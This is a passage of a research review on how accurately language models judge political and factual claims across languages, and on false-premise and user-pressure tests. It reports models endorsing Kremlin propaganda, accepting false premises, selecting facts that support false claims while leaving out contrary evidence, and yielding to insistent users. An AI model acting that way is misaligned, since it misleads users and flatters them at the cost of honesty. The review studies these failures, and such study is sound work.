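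Across the whole collection, GPT-3.5's error rate was 37.1% on claims about the economy and environment and 21.9% on claims about health and pandemics. It was 41.2% on claims phrased as facts and 21.3% on claims phrased as opinions. Saju and colleagues interpret the second gap as a sign that models rely on tone and plausibility. But GPT-3.5 itself sorted the claims into facts and opinions, and it classified the coronavirus story as an opinion and the Serbian statistic as a fact. The "opinions" may have been easier partly because they included more famous conspiracy theories, which a model could reject by recalling a rebuttal.

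Differences in language, topic, phrasing and date add up when they coincide. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 67.6% of Serbian claims that were about the economy or environment, phrased as facts and made before 2019. It was wrong on only 5.2% of German claims that were about health, phrased as opinions and made after 2019. Saju and colleagues tried to separate these influences with a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. The odds of a correct answer were still 57% lower for Arabic than for English, 50% lower for Italian and 42% lower for Polish. This is the study's best evidence that language or country itself affects accuracy. However, the controls were coarse because the regression used only five broad topics, so it would treat a claim about national inflation and one about a single town's bus fares as the same kind of claim.

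The share of false claims also varies by language, because Qazi and colleagues filled a language's quota with false claims when they could not find enough true ones. In Yao and colleagues' test without search, GPT-4o accepted 87% of true claims and rejected 38% of false ones. At those rates, it would score 62.5% in a language where half the claims were false and 47.8% in one where four-fifths were. A reader could easily mistake that 15-point drop for evidence that the model is worse at the second language. Qazi and colleagues' balanced regional comparison avoids this problem.

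Balancing does not help with claims that nobody could judge from text alone. One of the Southern claims was that a video showed voter fraud by India's ruling party in a 2022 state election. Without the video, a model can do little except abstain. If fact-checkers in the South write about videos and photographs more often, that alone would raise abstentions there. Saju and colleagues removed 5,204 claims that depended heavily on images or video, and GPT-4o still declined to judge 43% of the rest.

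### Ten African languages

In *AfrIFact*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, and removed some of these differences in half of their material. They collected more than 18,000 claims in English and ten African languages, from Swahili, with perhaps 100 million speakers, to Wolof, with about five million. For each claim, the model received a document and had to decide whether the document supported the claim, refuted it or lacked enough information. This task mainly tests reading, since the model does not have to remember the facts.

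For the health half, the team wrote 848 English claims based on World Health Organization articles, and translators put both claims and articles into the ten languages. For the culture and news half, native speakers wrote new claims in each language from Wikipedia pages and news reports about local leaders, history, food and events. GPT-5.2's accuracy, without worked examples or highlighted evidence, was:

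| | Translated health claims | Separate culture and news claims |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.3% | 97.5% |
| Average of ten African languages | 82.5% | 79.6% |
| Best African language | 87.0% (Amharic) | 91.5% (Twi) |
| Worst African language | 77.4% (Wolof) | 69.2% (Zulu) |

The gap between English and African languages is about 6 points on health, where the claims are the same in each language, and 18 points on culture and news, where they are not. Differences in difficulty probably explain part of the extra 12 points, because the English claims about culture and news were evidently easy and different people wrote the claims in each language. Some may also arise because culture and news are harder to read about in African languages than health is.

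The ranking of the languages also suggests that the amount of text available in a language predicts accuracy well when the claims are identical across languages, but poorly when each language has its own. Azime and colleagues list how much text each language has in a large web collection, from 2,400 megabytes for Swahili down to 25 for Twi and 5 for Wolof. On the translated health claims, languages with more text generally scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.77. On culture and news, the correlation was −0.24, and Twi scored 20 points higher than Swahili despite having far less text. When the researchers also highlighted the relevant sentences, the correlations were 0.70 for health and 0.39 for culture and news. None of these figures is precise, because the comparison covers only ten languages.

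Smaller open models did much worse, but often for reasons unrelated to African languages. On the health claims with highlighted evidence, AfriqueQwen-14B, a model adapted for African languages, averaged 34% in those languages and 33% in English, about what random guessing among three labels would give. Given three worked examples, it reached 77% in the African languages and 92% in English. Three examples are too few to teach a model ten languages, so its low initial scores came mostly from difficulty with the task itself.

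## Does the same claim get a different verdict in another language?

Azime and colleagues found a much smaller gap between English and African languages when they tested identical claims in each language. Using the same claims removes differences in topic, fame, date and phrasing, and keeps the share of false claims equal across languages. It also narrows down the cause of an error. If the same model rejects the Hale story in English but accepts it in Polish, then unless the English answer was a lucky guess, the model has the facts but failed to retrieve, use or express them in Polish.

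Translation can change a claim, though. "Voting is compulsory" is true in Brazil and false in the United States, so translating it from Portuguese without naming the country may change the right answer. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 2,156 questions of this kind in 12 languages, where only the language suggested a place. The models leaned towards American answers even in languages other than English, so a fair test has to name the place.

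### Eight models and 1,500 claims

The most direct test comes from Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*. They put 1,500 short claims, half of them true, to eight open models in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. The newest of the models dates from January 2025. Each prompt gave its instructions in the language of the claim but asked for the English word TRUE or FALSE. The models never wrote out an answer. The researchers measured how strongly each model favoured one word over the other as the next word:

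*s* = score(TRUE) − score(FALSE).

Half the claims were used for fitting, and AUROC was calculated from *s* on the other 750. AUROC suits this comparison because it depends only on how a model ranks the claims, so leaning towards "false" in Turkish doesn't lower a model's score.

| Model | AUROC, English | AUROC, mean of other languages | Lowest language | Correct in English but wrong in another language |
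|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.857 | 0.740 | Arabic, 0.523 | 25.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.834 | 0.704 | Arabic, 0.585 | 28.5% |
| Gemma-9B | 0.878 | 0.838 | Chinese, 0.762 | 12.1% |
| Mistral-24B | 0.888 | 0.866 | Chinese, 0.824 | 11.7% |
| Gemma-27B | 0.860 | 0.833 | Chinese, 0.790 | 16.1% |
| Qwen-32B | 0.885 | 0.879 | Chinese, 0.862 | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 0.875 | 0.861 | Arabic, 0.642 | 11.8% |
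| Llama-70B | 0.879 | 0.865 | Chinese, 0.820 | 10.5% |
| Mean | 0.870 | 0.823 | | 15.7% |

A correct English verdict turned into a wrong one about one time in six, and closer to one in ten for the largest models. The last column leaves out claims that a model got wrong in English but right in Arabic. There must have been some of these, because several of the larger models did slightly better in certain languages than in English. Qwen-32B, for example, scored 0.892 in Russian.

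The two smallest models account for most of the average gap of 0.046. The average gap among the other six is about 0.02, but one of those six figures looks wrong. DeepSeek's reported mean of 0.861 matches the average of its scores in six languages, leaving out Arabic. Including Arabic lowers the mean to 0.830 and raises DeepSeek's gap from 0.014 to 0.045.

DeepSeek also shows that a software fault can be mistaken for a language gap. In an early run, the program that splits text into pieces for the model discarded every non-Latin character, so DeepSeek received the same empty prompt for every Arabic, Chinese and Russian claim. Its Chinese score rose from 0.501 to 0.855 once the researchers fixed the fault. The Arabic score stayed low, and the researchers do not explain why.

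### Weaker representation and poorer read-out

To find out where the gap arises, Ahmad and colleagues trained a linear probe on each model's activations and compared it with the model's own verdict. Let *P* be the probe's AUROC and *R* the AUROC of the model's verdict, which the paper calls the read-out. The gap then splits into two parts:

*R*(English) − *R*(other) = [*P*(English) − *P*(other)] + {[*P*(other) − *R*(other)] − [*P*(English) − *R*(English)]}.

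The first part measures how much less clearly the activations separate true from false outside English. The probe scored 0.935 in English and 0.910 in other languages, a shortfall of 0.026 before rounding. The second part, an expression failure, measures how much more of that information the model fails to use outside English. The model's verdict scored 0.066 below the probe in English and 0.086 below it in other languages, which adds 0.021. The clearest case is Llama-3B in Arabic, where the probe reached 0.871 but the model's verdicts were close to guessing.

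The models vary widely around these averages. By the same arithmetic, poorer read-out contributes 0.087 to Llama-3B's gap and 0.060 to Mistral-7B's, but only 0.002 to Qwen-32B's and 0.001 to Llama-70B's. Weaker representation accounts for about two-thirds of Qwen-32B's small gap and nearly all of Llama-70B's.

The test format may also cause some of the read-out loss. A model asked a question in Arabic may be more likely to reply with the Arabic word for "true" than the English one, which a comparison between TRUE and FALSE would miss. An Arabic speaker who let the model answer freely might see better verdicts than the 0.523 implies. Ahmad and colleagues used only this format, so their results don't cover open-ended answers or models that reason first. They also trained and tested the probe on the same kinds of claim, which leaves open whether it would work on unfamiliar kinds.

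### Correcting the activations

If the activations contain the information but the model doesn't use it, moving them to where the model can use it should improve its verdicts. Ahmad and colleagues call their method for doing this RoSh, for rotation and shift. In their toy example, each activation has three numbers, and the model's verdict depends only on the first.

| Claim | English | Arabic | Arabic after subtracting its mean | After rotation |
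|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (2, 1, 0) | (4, 7, 0) | (−1, 2, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| True | (2, −1, 0) | (6, 7, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |
| False | (−2, 1, 0) | (4, 3, 0) | (−1, −2, 0) | (−2, 1, 0) |
| False | (−2, −1, 0) | (6, 3, 0) | (1, −2, 0) | (−2, −1, 0) |

In English, the first number is 2 for true claims and −2 for false ones, so every verdict is correct. In Arabic, it is 4 or 6 for both, so the verdicts are no better than chance. The Arabic activations still separate the claims perfectly, but by the second number, which is 7 for true claims and 3 for false ones. Subtracting the Arabic mean, (5, 5, 0), centres the points. A quarter turn then takes (*x*, *y*, *z*) to (*y*, −*x*, *z*), which moves every claim to the position of its English version. The last step adds the English mean, which is zero here.

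For a real activation **h**, with thousands of numbers, the correction is

**h** → (**h** − **m**(other)) **R** + **m**(English),

where each **m** is a mean and **R** is a rotation (strictly, it may include a reflection). The researchers find **R** from the 750 fitting claims. If the rows of **A** hold the centred activations for the foreign versions and the rows of **B** those for the English ones, they choose the **R** that makes **AR** as close as possible to **B**. This step doesn't use the truth of the claims. They did use it to choose which layers to correct, up to three for each language. At test time, the model sees only the foreign version of a new claim.

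RoSh raised the mean score in languages other than English from 0.823 to 0.859 and cut the gap with English from 0.046 to 0.011. Llama-3B's Arabic score rose from 0.523 to 0.841. Of the claims that models judged correctly in English, the share they did not judge correctly in another language fell from 15.7% to 12.3%.

Any change to the activations might have helped, so the researchers tested several besides RoSh. Models scored 0.820 with no correction and 0.853 with RoSh. A random rotation lowered the score to 0.658, and a rotation fitted on mismatched claims lowered it to 0.621. An unrestricted linear map, which can stretch and flatten as well as rotate, scored 0.786. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) gives some independent support for relating languages by a rotation. Across models trained separately on different languages, a single rotation matched sentences with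 their translations 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it.

A rotation and a shift can be undone exactly, so they don't change the information in the activations about whether a claim is true. An improvement therefore means that the information was already there and the model was not using it. For the small models, this is strong evidence of expression failure, at least in this answer format.

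RoSh closed 75% of the gap on average, but by the researchers' own split, expression failure (poorer read-out) accounts for less than half of the gap, 0.021 out of 0.046. The rest of the improvement came from making the read-out more efficient in other languages than it is in English. The researchers used labelled claims to choose which layers to correct for each foreign language, but did no such tuning for English. Mistral-7B's Portuguese score rose from 0.646 to 0.896, well above its English score of 0.834. The 75% figure also leaves Arabic out of DeepSeek's average. With Arabic included, RoSh closes about 22% of DeepSeek's gap instead of 80%, and the average for the eight models falls to about 68%.

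### What kind of claims were they?

All 1,500 claims in the study by Ahmad and colleagues come from BMLAMA-53, a collection of encyclopedic facts, according to its appendix. Yet they describe the claims as a mix of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts, and say that the gap is as wide on one half as on the other, without reporting separate results for the two halves. Claims about twin cities, shared borders and official languages make up 73% of the set. A typical false one is "Croatia shares border with Bulgaria." The study therefore provides little direct evidence about political misinformation.

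These claims have one advantage for testing truth-tracking. The collection creates its false claims by swapping in a wrong name, and hardly anyone will have published a rebuttal of a false border claim that nobody believes. The models had to reject such claims using their knowledge of the places, and they did so fairly well. However, these facts are far better documented than a council vote.

Some of the measured gap may also come from ungrammatical translations. BMLAMA-53 fills in templates without adjusting the grammar, so the Polish version of the Croatia claim leaves "Bulgaria" in the wrong case. None of the eight languages tested is among the least resourced, so the gap could be much wider in Wolof or Sinhala.

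RoSh also improved results on two benchmarks from other researchers, neither of which contains news claims. Ghorbanpour, Fierro and colleagues (2026) had used both to test latent-space intervention, which trains one small network per layer to bring different languages into a shared internal space.

| Average gain, in percentage points | Latent-space intervention | RoSh |
|---|---|---|
| KLAR, accuracy (three models) | 0.44 | 5.63 |
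| KLAR, agreement with English (three models) | 1.02 | 5.48 |
| mParaRel, agreement with English (one model) | 0.27 | 2.24 |

The comparison favours RoSh, but Ahmad and colleagues copied the figures in the first column from the earlier paper and ran only their own method. The two teams also split the data differently, and the uncorrected models scored about two to four points lower on KLAR accuracy in the RoSh runs, so they had more room to improve.

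### Answers that vary more

A model may also favour the same answer in both languages but give it less reliably in one. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, argue that this explains most language gaps. One of their questions is when Kreeda Bharti, an organisation with a Wikipedia page only in Hindi, was established. Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the right year, 1992, in Hindi. In other languages its answers are often wrong but scatter around 1992. If the model had no access to the fact outside Hindi, its guesses should fall almost anywhere.

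In their account, the model ranks the possible answers the same way in both languages but spreads its probability more evenly in the second. For a true-or-false question their formula becomes simple. If the model gives its favoured verdict with probability *c* in the first language, it gives the same verdict in the second with probability

*c*′ = 1 / [1 + ((1 − *c*) / *c*)^γ],

where γ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means more spreading. With γ at 0.5, a probability of 99% falls to 91%, 90% falls to 75%, and 60% falls to 55%. A model that has learned a rebuttal thoroughly would keep most of its reliability in another language, while one that is fairly but not completely sure would lose more. Asking several times and taking the majority answer would recover the original verdict in each case.

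Piratla and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1 each question ten times. Agreement between the languages rose as they combined more responses. They estimate that on 90–95% of questions, the answers in the two languages centre on the same response. That response can still be wrong, so majority voting makes a model more consistent but not necessarily more truthful.

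This explanation does not fit Llama-3B's Arabic results well. If Arabic weakened the model's preference between TRUE and FALSE by the same factor on every claim, the ranking of the claims would stay the same, and so would the AUROC. Instead, the AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.523, which means the ranking became much worse at separating true claims from false ones. Both accounts could still be right, since one team studied small open models in a single pass and the other studied much stronger models over repeated answers.

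Names seem to cause much of the drop in accuracy between languages. When Piratla and colleagues translated a question but kept its names as they appeared in the original language, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60–70% of the accuracy they had lost on fully translated questions. This matters for local politics because many councillors' names have no established spelling in another script.

The gap between languages also depends on the type of fact. All five models that Piratla and colleagues tested had significant gaps on facts from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language. Qwen-32B had almost no gap on the borders and twin cities that Ahmad and colleagues tested. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) may explain the difference. It found less inconsistency in larger models and attributes this to their capacity to store information in each language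 separately. A large model may have learned in eight languages that Colorado borders Wyoming, but may have learned about a vote in Tarnbridge only in English. Small gaps on widely published facts therefore don't reliably predict gaps on local facts.

### Translating the claim into English

Singhal and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and other models judge claims more accurately after translation into English, using either Google Translate or the model's own translation. Translation lowered accuracy for Romance, Slavic and Turkic languages, but accuracy for Indo-Aryan languages and Georgian was as high or higher with it. The models' own translations worked slightly better than Google's. Accuracy was low throughout, partly because the models had to choose among five grades of truth, so random guessing would score 20%. The largest Llama model scored 36.0% on Slavic claims without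 translation and 33.5% on English ones.

Whether translating claims into English helps seems to depend on how weak the model is in the original language, but the evidence is mixed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) found that translating Greek and Romanian claims into English closed much, but not all, of the gap. Romanian is a Romance language, and Singhal and colleagues found that translation did harm for Romance languages. Shah also supplied evidence with each claim, which may explain the difference.

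Piratla and colleagues measured how often a model answered a question correctly both in the original language and in another. Translating the question into English beforehand raised this score for three of the five models, although the paper's text says two. DeepSeek-R1 gained most, rising from 23.7% to 36.2%, while GPT-5 fell from 50.9% to 50.1%. Showing the question together with five translations raised the score for all five models, with GPT-5 reaching 54.8%. However, those translations came with the dataset, and an ordinary user wouldn't have them.

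### Claims about wars and elections

Texts in different languages may give conflicting accounts of political events, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with borders and founding dates. Since 2023, researchers have put the same political statements or questions to chatbots in English, Russian and Ukrainian, in work such as *In Generative AI we Trust* (2023) and *LLMs as information warriors?* (2024). One question in the 2024 study was whether Ukraine had made up the massacre at Bucha.

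The organisation Policy Genome published a newer test in January 2026. According to Euronews (2026), the organisation put seven questions about Russian disinformation to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Alice, an assistant from the Russian company Yandex. Ihor Samokhodskyi, who wrote the study, says that the four Western chatbots answered 86–95% of the questions correctly and never endorsed propaganda outright. With seven questions in three languages, that would be 18 to 20 correct answers out of 21.

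By contrast, Yandex's Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in six of seven Russian answers (86%) and refused six of seven English questions (86%), Samokhodskyi reported in the Kyiv Independent. Ignorance is unlikely to explain such a regular split, which looks more like the result of a decision at Yandex.

A larger study found that language had less effect. *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds* (Desmarais, 2025) reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek more than 300 questions about the war, in five languages. Nearly a fifth of the answers cited Russian state sources. But dev.ua reports that the language of the question did not significantly affect how likely the models were to give pro-Russian answers. Fact-checkers and journalists have rebutted the best-known claims about this war in many languages, which may help keep the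 verdicts consistent across languages.

The clearest example of a current model contradicting itself concerns an election. In September 2026, Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* asked models why the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election was annulled, which the country's constitutional court had done in December 2024. In two of the three rounds of testing, all without web search, Qwen3.7 Plus acknowledged the annulment when asked in Russian but said in English and Romanian that there had been none. When a differently worded question asked about the same election, the model confirmed the annulment in English every time, so it could state the fact in English but did not do so reliably. Because the English answer was wrong where the Russian one was right, this case is a reason for caution about methods that bring a model's answers in other languages closer to its English ones.

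Other apparent reversals depend partly on definitions. In all five rounds, Grok 4.6 answered in Ukrainian that Marine Le Pen's National Rally was pro-Russian and in French that it was not. The answers in both languages described the party's ties to Russia, but the French ones used a narrower definition of "pro-Russian". On two questions about American elections, including whether non-citizens vote in large enough numbers to change federal results, Policy Genome confirmed no difference between languages for any of seven models. It ran 23 audits with only a few rounds per question, so a few reversals could be due to chance.

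When models could search the web, the language of the question also changed what they found. Russian state or state-linked media appeared in the saved search results for 14 of 98 Russian-language answers and for none of the matching English ones. Policy Genome notes that this does not prove the models read or used those pages.

The strongest evidence that language changes political answers concerns favourability rather than truth. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared each pair of answers, which were unlabelled and translated into one language. They judged the answer originally given in Chinese more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% on questions unrelated to China. Across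 37 other countries, the less free a country's press was, the more favourably models tended to describe its government in the local language relative to English.

Waight and colleagues trace the effect to training data. In one open dataset, 1.64% of the Chinese documents shared long passages with state-coordinated media. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions. The researchers also trained Llama 2 13B on 6,400 articles scripted by the state. When asked about China in Chinese, the newly trained model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. The researchers acknowledge in Good Authority that the commercial models in the paper are now essentially retired, but they have replicated the main audits with newer models.

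Greater model size did not reduce the difference between languages here. Another model judged GPT-4o's Chinese answers more favourable than its English ones in 84.0% of pairs, compared with 72.6% for GPT-3.5. In Ahmad and colleagues' factual tests, by contrast, larger models mostly had smaller gaps. Majority voting would not remove the difference either if the answers in each language centre on a different view. Waight and colleagues note that a company could hide the difference by translating every question internally, but the influence of state media would remain.

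A claim can therefore have many rebuttals in English and few in the language of the country it concerns. This is most likely when the claim is about a national leader whom foreign journalists cover. A false claim about a provincial governor in a country with a controlled press may have no rebuttal in any language, so a model could give the same wrong verdict in every language.

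## Do models assert falsehoods that they could have rejected?

Most of the tests so far asked a model directly whether a claim was true. People also take false claims for granted while asking about something else, as in the leading questions that de la Fuente and colleagues put to chatbots. *CREPE* (2022) found false assumptions in about a quarter of questions on online forums. Someone in Tarnbridge might ask whether residents were angry about Hale's vote to close the library, and a model that describes their anger repeats the false claim that Hale voted to close it.

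Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition, and a question with a false presupposition is a loaded question. Researchers can ask a model about a fact directly, then ask a loaded question about the same fact and compare the answers. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023) reported that language models of the time could judge simple facts, such as whether the sun has eyes, but failed on questions that assumed the opposite, such as "How many eyes does the sun have?"

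### German party positions

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, applied this method to politics. They took party positions on 38 policy statements from the *Wahl-O-Mat* guide for the 2024 European election and covered four parties: Die Linke (left), the SPD (centre-left), the CDU/CSU (centre-right) and the AfD (far right). The AfD, for example, supports permanent border controls between EU countries, which leads to three kinds of question:

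- Is it true that the AfD is in favour of permanent border controls? (The right answer is yes.)
- Is it true that the AfD is not in favour of them? (The right answer is no.)
- Did voters resent the fact that the AfD is not in favour of them? (The right answer corrects the premise.)

The first two questions test knowledge, and both are needed because a model that says yes to everything gets only one of them right. The researchers varied the verb in the third question, using "discover", "notice" and "regret" among others, which produced 882 loaded questions from 147 party positions.

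They asked GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B each question three times in German. Seven annotators judged whether each answer to a loaded question accepted the false premise, rejected it or was too imprecise to classify. If a model responded that it lacked the knowledge to answer, this counted as a rejection.

| Model | Direct answers correct | False premise rejected | False premise accepted | Imprecise |
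|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 38.1% | 41.4% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51.4% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.6% | 10.4% | 64.1% | 25.5% |

GPT-4o answered about three-quarters of the direct questions correctly but rejected the premise in fewer than two-fifths of its answers to loaded ones. These averages alone don't show that it accepted falsehoods it could have rejected, because the failures might all concern positions it did not know. Lachenmaier and colleagues therefore grouped the loaded questions by how many of the six direct answers about the same position were right. These are GPT-4o's results:

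| Direct answers correct | Researchers' label | Premise accepted all three times | Premise rejected all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | False belief | 85.4% | 0% |
| 2–3 | No or weak belief | 40.6% | 6.3% |
| 4–5 | Moderate belief | 31.3% | 9.1% |
| 6 | Strong correct belief | 8.3% | 52.7% |

(The paper's appendix prints the totals for weak and moderate belief the wrong way round, which the table corrects.)

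Knowledge made a difference. GPT-4o rarely rejected a premise consistently unless it had answered all six direct questions correctly. Even when it had, it did not consistently reject the premise in almost half of the loaded questions. It accepted the premise every time in 8.3% of the loaded questions and gave mixed or vague answers to another 39%. A user who asked one of these questions once might get a correction, a repetition of the falsehood or neither.

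GPT-4o also accepted premises that matched its false beliefs more reliably than it rejected premises that contradicted its correct ones. This comparison is less secure than it looks, because the false-belief group appears from the percentages to have had only 48 loaded questions, based on eight party positions, seven of them from the SPD.

Mistral-7B was much less likely to reject a false premise that its own direct answers contradicted. It accepted the premise every time for a third of the questions on which all six of its direct answers were right. Llama-3-8B's responses were mostly imprecise, whether or not its direct answers were right.

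### Reluctance to contradict, or failure to check?

If GPT-4o gives six right answers about a party's position and then accepts the opposite, a lack of knowledge cannot explain the error. As in the *MASK* benchmark, the model's answer contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that models imitate face-saving, the human habit of avoiding contradictions that might embarrass the other person.

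Their evidence comes from two kinds of direct question, those whose correct answer is yes and those whose correct answer is no. GPT-4o answered 89.5% of the first kind correctly and 63.6% of the second. For Mistral-7B the figures were 80.1% and 43.1%, while Llama-3-8B showed almost no difference. Face-saving would produce such gaps, but so would a general habit of answering yes. The direct questions are also neutral, so they express no user belief that the model could be reluctant to contradict.

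A different explanation is that the model never checks the premise, because the question asks about something else. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) tested Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English, by presenting false versions of 25 facts in five ways. The model accepted 18 of the 25 falsehoods when the prompt assumed them and asked about something else. It accepted only one to four when the prompt stated the falsehood openly and then asked for the truth. A model that avoided all disagreement should have accepted the openly stated falsehoods too. However, asking for the truth invites a correction, so politeness may still have played some part.

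*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) also supports the idea that models don't check premises. In its experiments, models were given equally coherent but unsupported premises and adopted only the ones that helped to answer the question. Politeness doesn't explain that difference. The false premise about Hale helps in the same way, because it supplies the event that residents are supposedly angry about.

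Letting models reason before answering raised their overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026), which suggests that failing to check is not the whole problem. The researchers turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into questions with five levels of presupposition, from a neutral inquiry to a demand for an article with evidence for the claim. Reasoning models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, still failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims overall and 37–70% at the strongest wording.

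The researchers then read 240 answers in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim, along with the written reasoning. The reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57% of cases. In 43%, the model selected facts that supported the claim, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. These failures look more like giving users what they want than like oversight. They are also closer to dishonesty than oversight is, since a model that never considers whether Hale voted has not hidden anything.

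Many failures on loaded questions probably still occur because the model cannot detect the false premise. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used 500 questions with sound premises and 500 with false ones, all from Reddit users. When asked directly whether the premises were sound, Qwen2.5-7B gave the questions with sound premises an average score of 0.93 and those with false premises 0.84. The model barely distinguished the two, so it cannot have detected every false premise it failed to correct.

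### Rejecting a claim because of who it is about

GPT-4o rejected false premises about the AfD far more often than those about other parties. Lachenmaier and colleagues interpret this as a general tendency to reject misinformation about the AfD, regardless of what the model knows. But GPT-4o also knew the AfD's positions best, which explains much of the difference. The middle column below is calculated from the percentages in the paper's appendix.

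| Party | Answers that rejected the premise | Loaded questions with all six direct answers right | Share of those with the premise rejected every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfD | 60.5% | 69% | 56.9% |
| Die Linke | 39.9% | 49% | 51.9% |
| CDU/CSU | 26.1% | 26% | 46.3% |
| SPD | 26.0% | 31% | 50.0% |

GPT-4o's rejection rates differed by about 11 points between parties where it had answered every direct question correctly, compared with 34 points overall. Overall, it rejected the premise every time for 44% of AfD questions and 17% of CDU/CSU questions. If it had answered direct questions about the CDU/CSU as accurately as those about the AfD, and kept the same rejection rates at each level of accuracy, the 17% would have been about 34%. Well over half of the gap between these two parties therefore comes from the difference in knowledge about them.

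The remainder is harder to explain by what GPT-4o knew. On positions where it gave only two or three correct direct answers, it still rejected the premise every time for 25% of the loaded questions about the AfD, compared with 8.3% for the CDU/CSU and none for the SPD and Die Linke. Some of these rejections may have been admissions of ignorance, which would be the right response to an unknown position, but it would be odd for GPT-4o to make them so unevenly across parties. The evidence is also thin, since the 25% is six of 24 loaded questions, all based on just four AfD positions.

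Every loaded question in this analysis contained a falsehood, so a model that tends to reject claims about the AfD would look truthful, even if it also rejected accurate but surprising ones. Correct rejections are evidence that a model distinguishes true claims from false ones only if it also accepts comparable true claims. Lachenmaier and colleagues also collected answers to loaded questions with true premises, which could test this, but did not analyse those answers.

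Reputation can still be useful evidence. Someone who knew only that the AfD is a far-right party could guess that it favours border controls. But guessing from reputation would fail wherever the party's position was unexpected, and it would not help with Hale, whose views are unknown outside Tarnbridge.

A companion study, *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025), shows how well a model can reject false premises by judging plausibility alone. The two studies together form the FLEX benchmark (False Presupposition Linguistic Evaluation eXperiment). Sieker and colleagues invented events in which a German party leader appeared at another party's conference. One of their 1,104 questions asked whether the audience had applauded when Janine Wissler of Die Linke stopped her magic show at the AfD conference. Probably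 nobody has published a rebuttal of the magic show, so these premises are close to low-rebuttal claims, although the politicians are famous.

GPT-4o rejected 84.1% of these premises, Llama-3-8B 15.6% and Mistral-7B 2.4%. GPT-4o's rate depended heavily on how likely the event sounded:

| Invented event | Premise rejected by GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Unlikely activity, such as karaoke | 94.3% |
| Ordinary activity, such as a speech | 73.7% |
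| Die Linke and AfD | 91.4% |
| CDU and AfD | 91.7% |
| SPD and CDU | 83.4% |
| Die Linke and SPD | 69.7% |

In one answer, GPT-4o denied that the SPD's Lars Klingbeil had spoken at a CDU conference and added that such an appearance would be unusual. This sensible reasoning shows that the model could reject a claim without recalling a rebuttal. But it works least well on ordinary-sounding events, such as a local councillor voting on a library.

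Party names still have mostly small effects on newer models. In one variant of their voting-guide tests, Peters and colleagues replaced real party names with labels such as "Party A". When the supplied text left a party's position unclear, the models represented the text slightly more faithfully for most parties without the names. But for the new party BSW, GPT-5.4 and Qwen did clearly worse without the name. The researchers suspect that models fill gaps with what they already associate with a party, though they infer this from the pattern of answers and did not measure it.

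### User pressure and claims that are hard to check

The German results may not apply to local politics or to current models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and *MultiHoax* (2025) notes that recent models easily handle the simple false-premise questions that earlier ones failed. The four parties are national and well documented, and all the questions were in German. Lachenmaier and colleagues also didn't measure how many rebuttals existed for each falsehood, so their results can't show whether rebuttals make rejection more likely. *MÖVE* (2026), a newer benchmark for the German public sector, also asks models for party positions from the *Wahl-O-Mat*. Adding loaded questions to it would be a simple way to update the German findings.

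No 2026 study seems to have compared loaded questions about famous and obscure political falsehoods. The closest substitute is *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), in which Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared claims that are easy and hard to check. They asked eight current models a question, then had a scripted user insist on a wrong answer three times. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3 Flash, all had reasoning switched off. About half of the easily checked facts came from science and mathematics, and many of the rest came from civics. On these facts, the models ended up adopting the user's answer in only 1.3% of conversations.

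The hard cases were logic puzzles, and for each one the researchers used a program to calculate the smallest number of clues that together rule out the user's answer. Models adopted the user's wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough and in 48.0% when it took 12 or 16. On the harder puzzle questions, they adopted it 3.5% of the time if they could reliably solve the problem and 35.5% of the time if they could not. Most of these errors therefore came from models that did not have a correct answer to begin with.

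Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna never gave in on a reasoning problem when they could reason at maximum effort. This is some evidence that they would reject a version of the Hale story in which they know both dates and only have to combine them. It is weaker evidence about cases where a model lacks the relevant knowledge, because a reasoning problem contains everything needed to solve it. Questions about quantities that nobody has measured are closer to the case of an unknown council vote. On those questions, with reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5 never asserted the user's invented figure, but Gemini 3 Flash did so in 35.6% of conversations. Models may be more cautious about exact figures than about ordinary-sounding political events, so they could assert local rumours more often.

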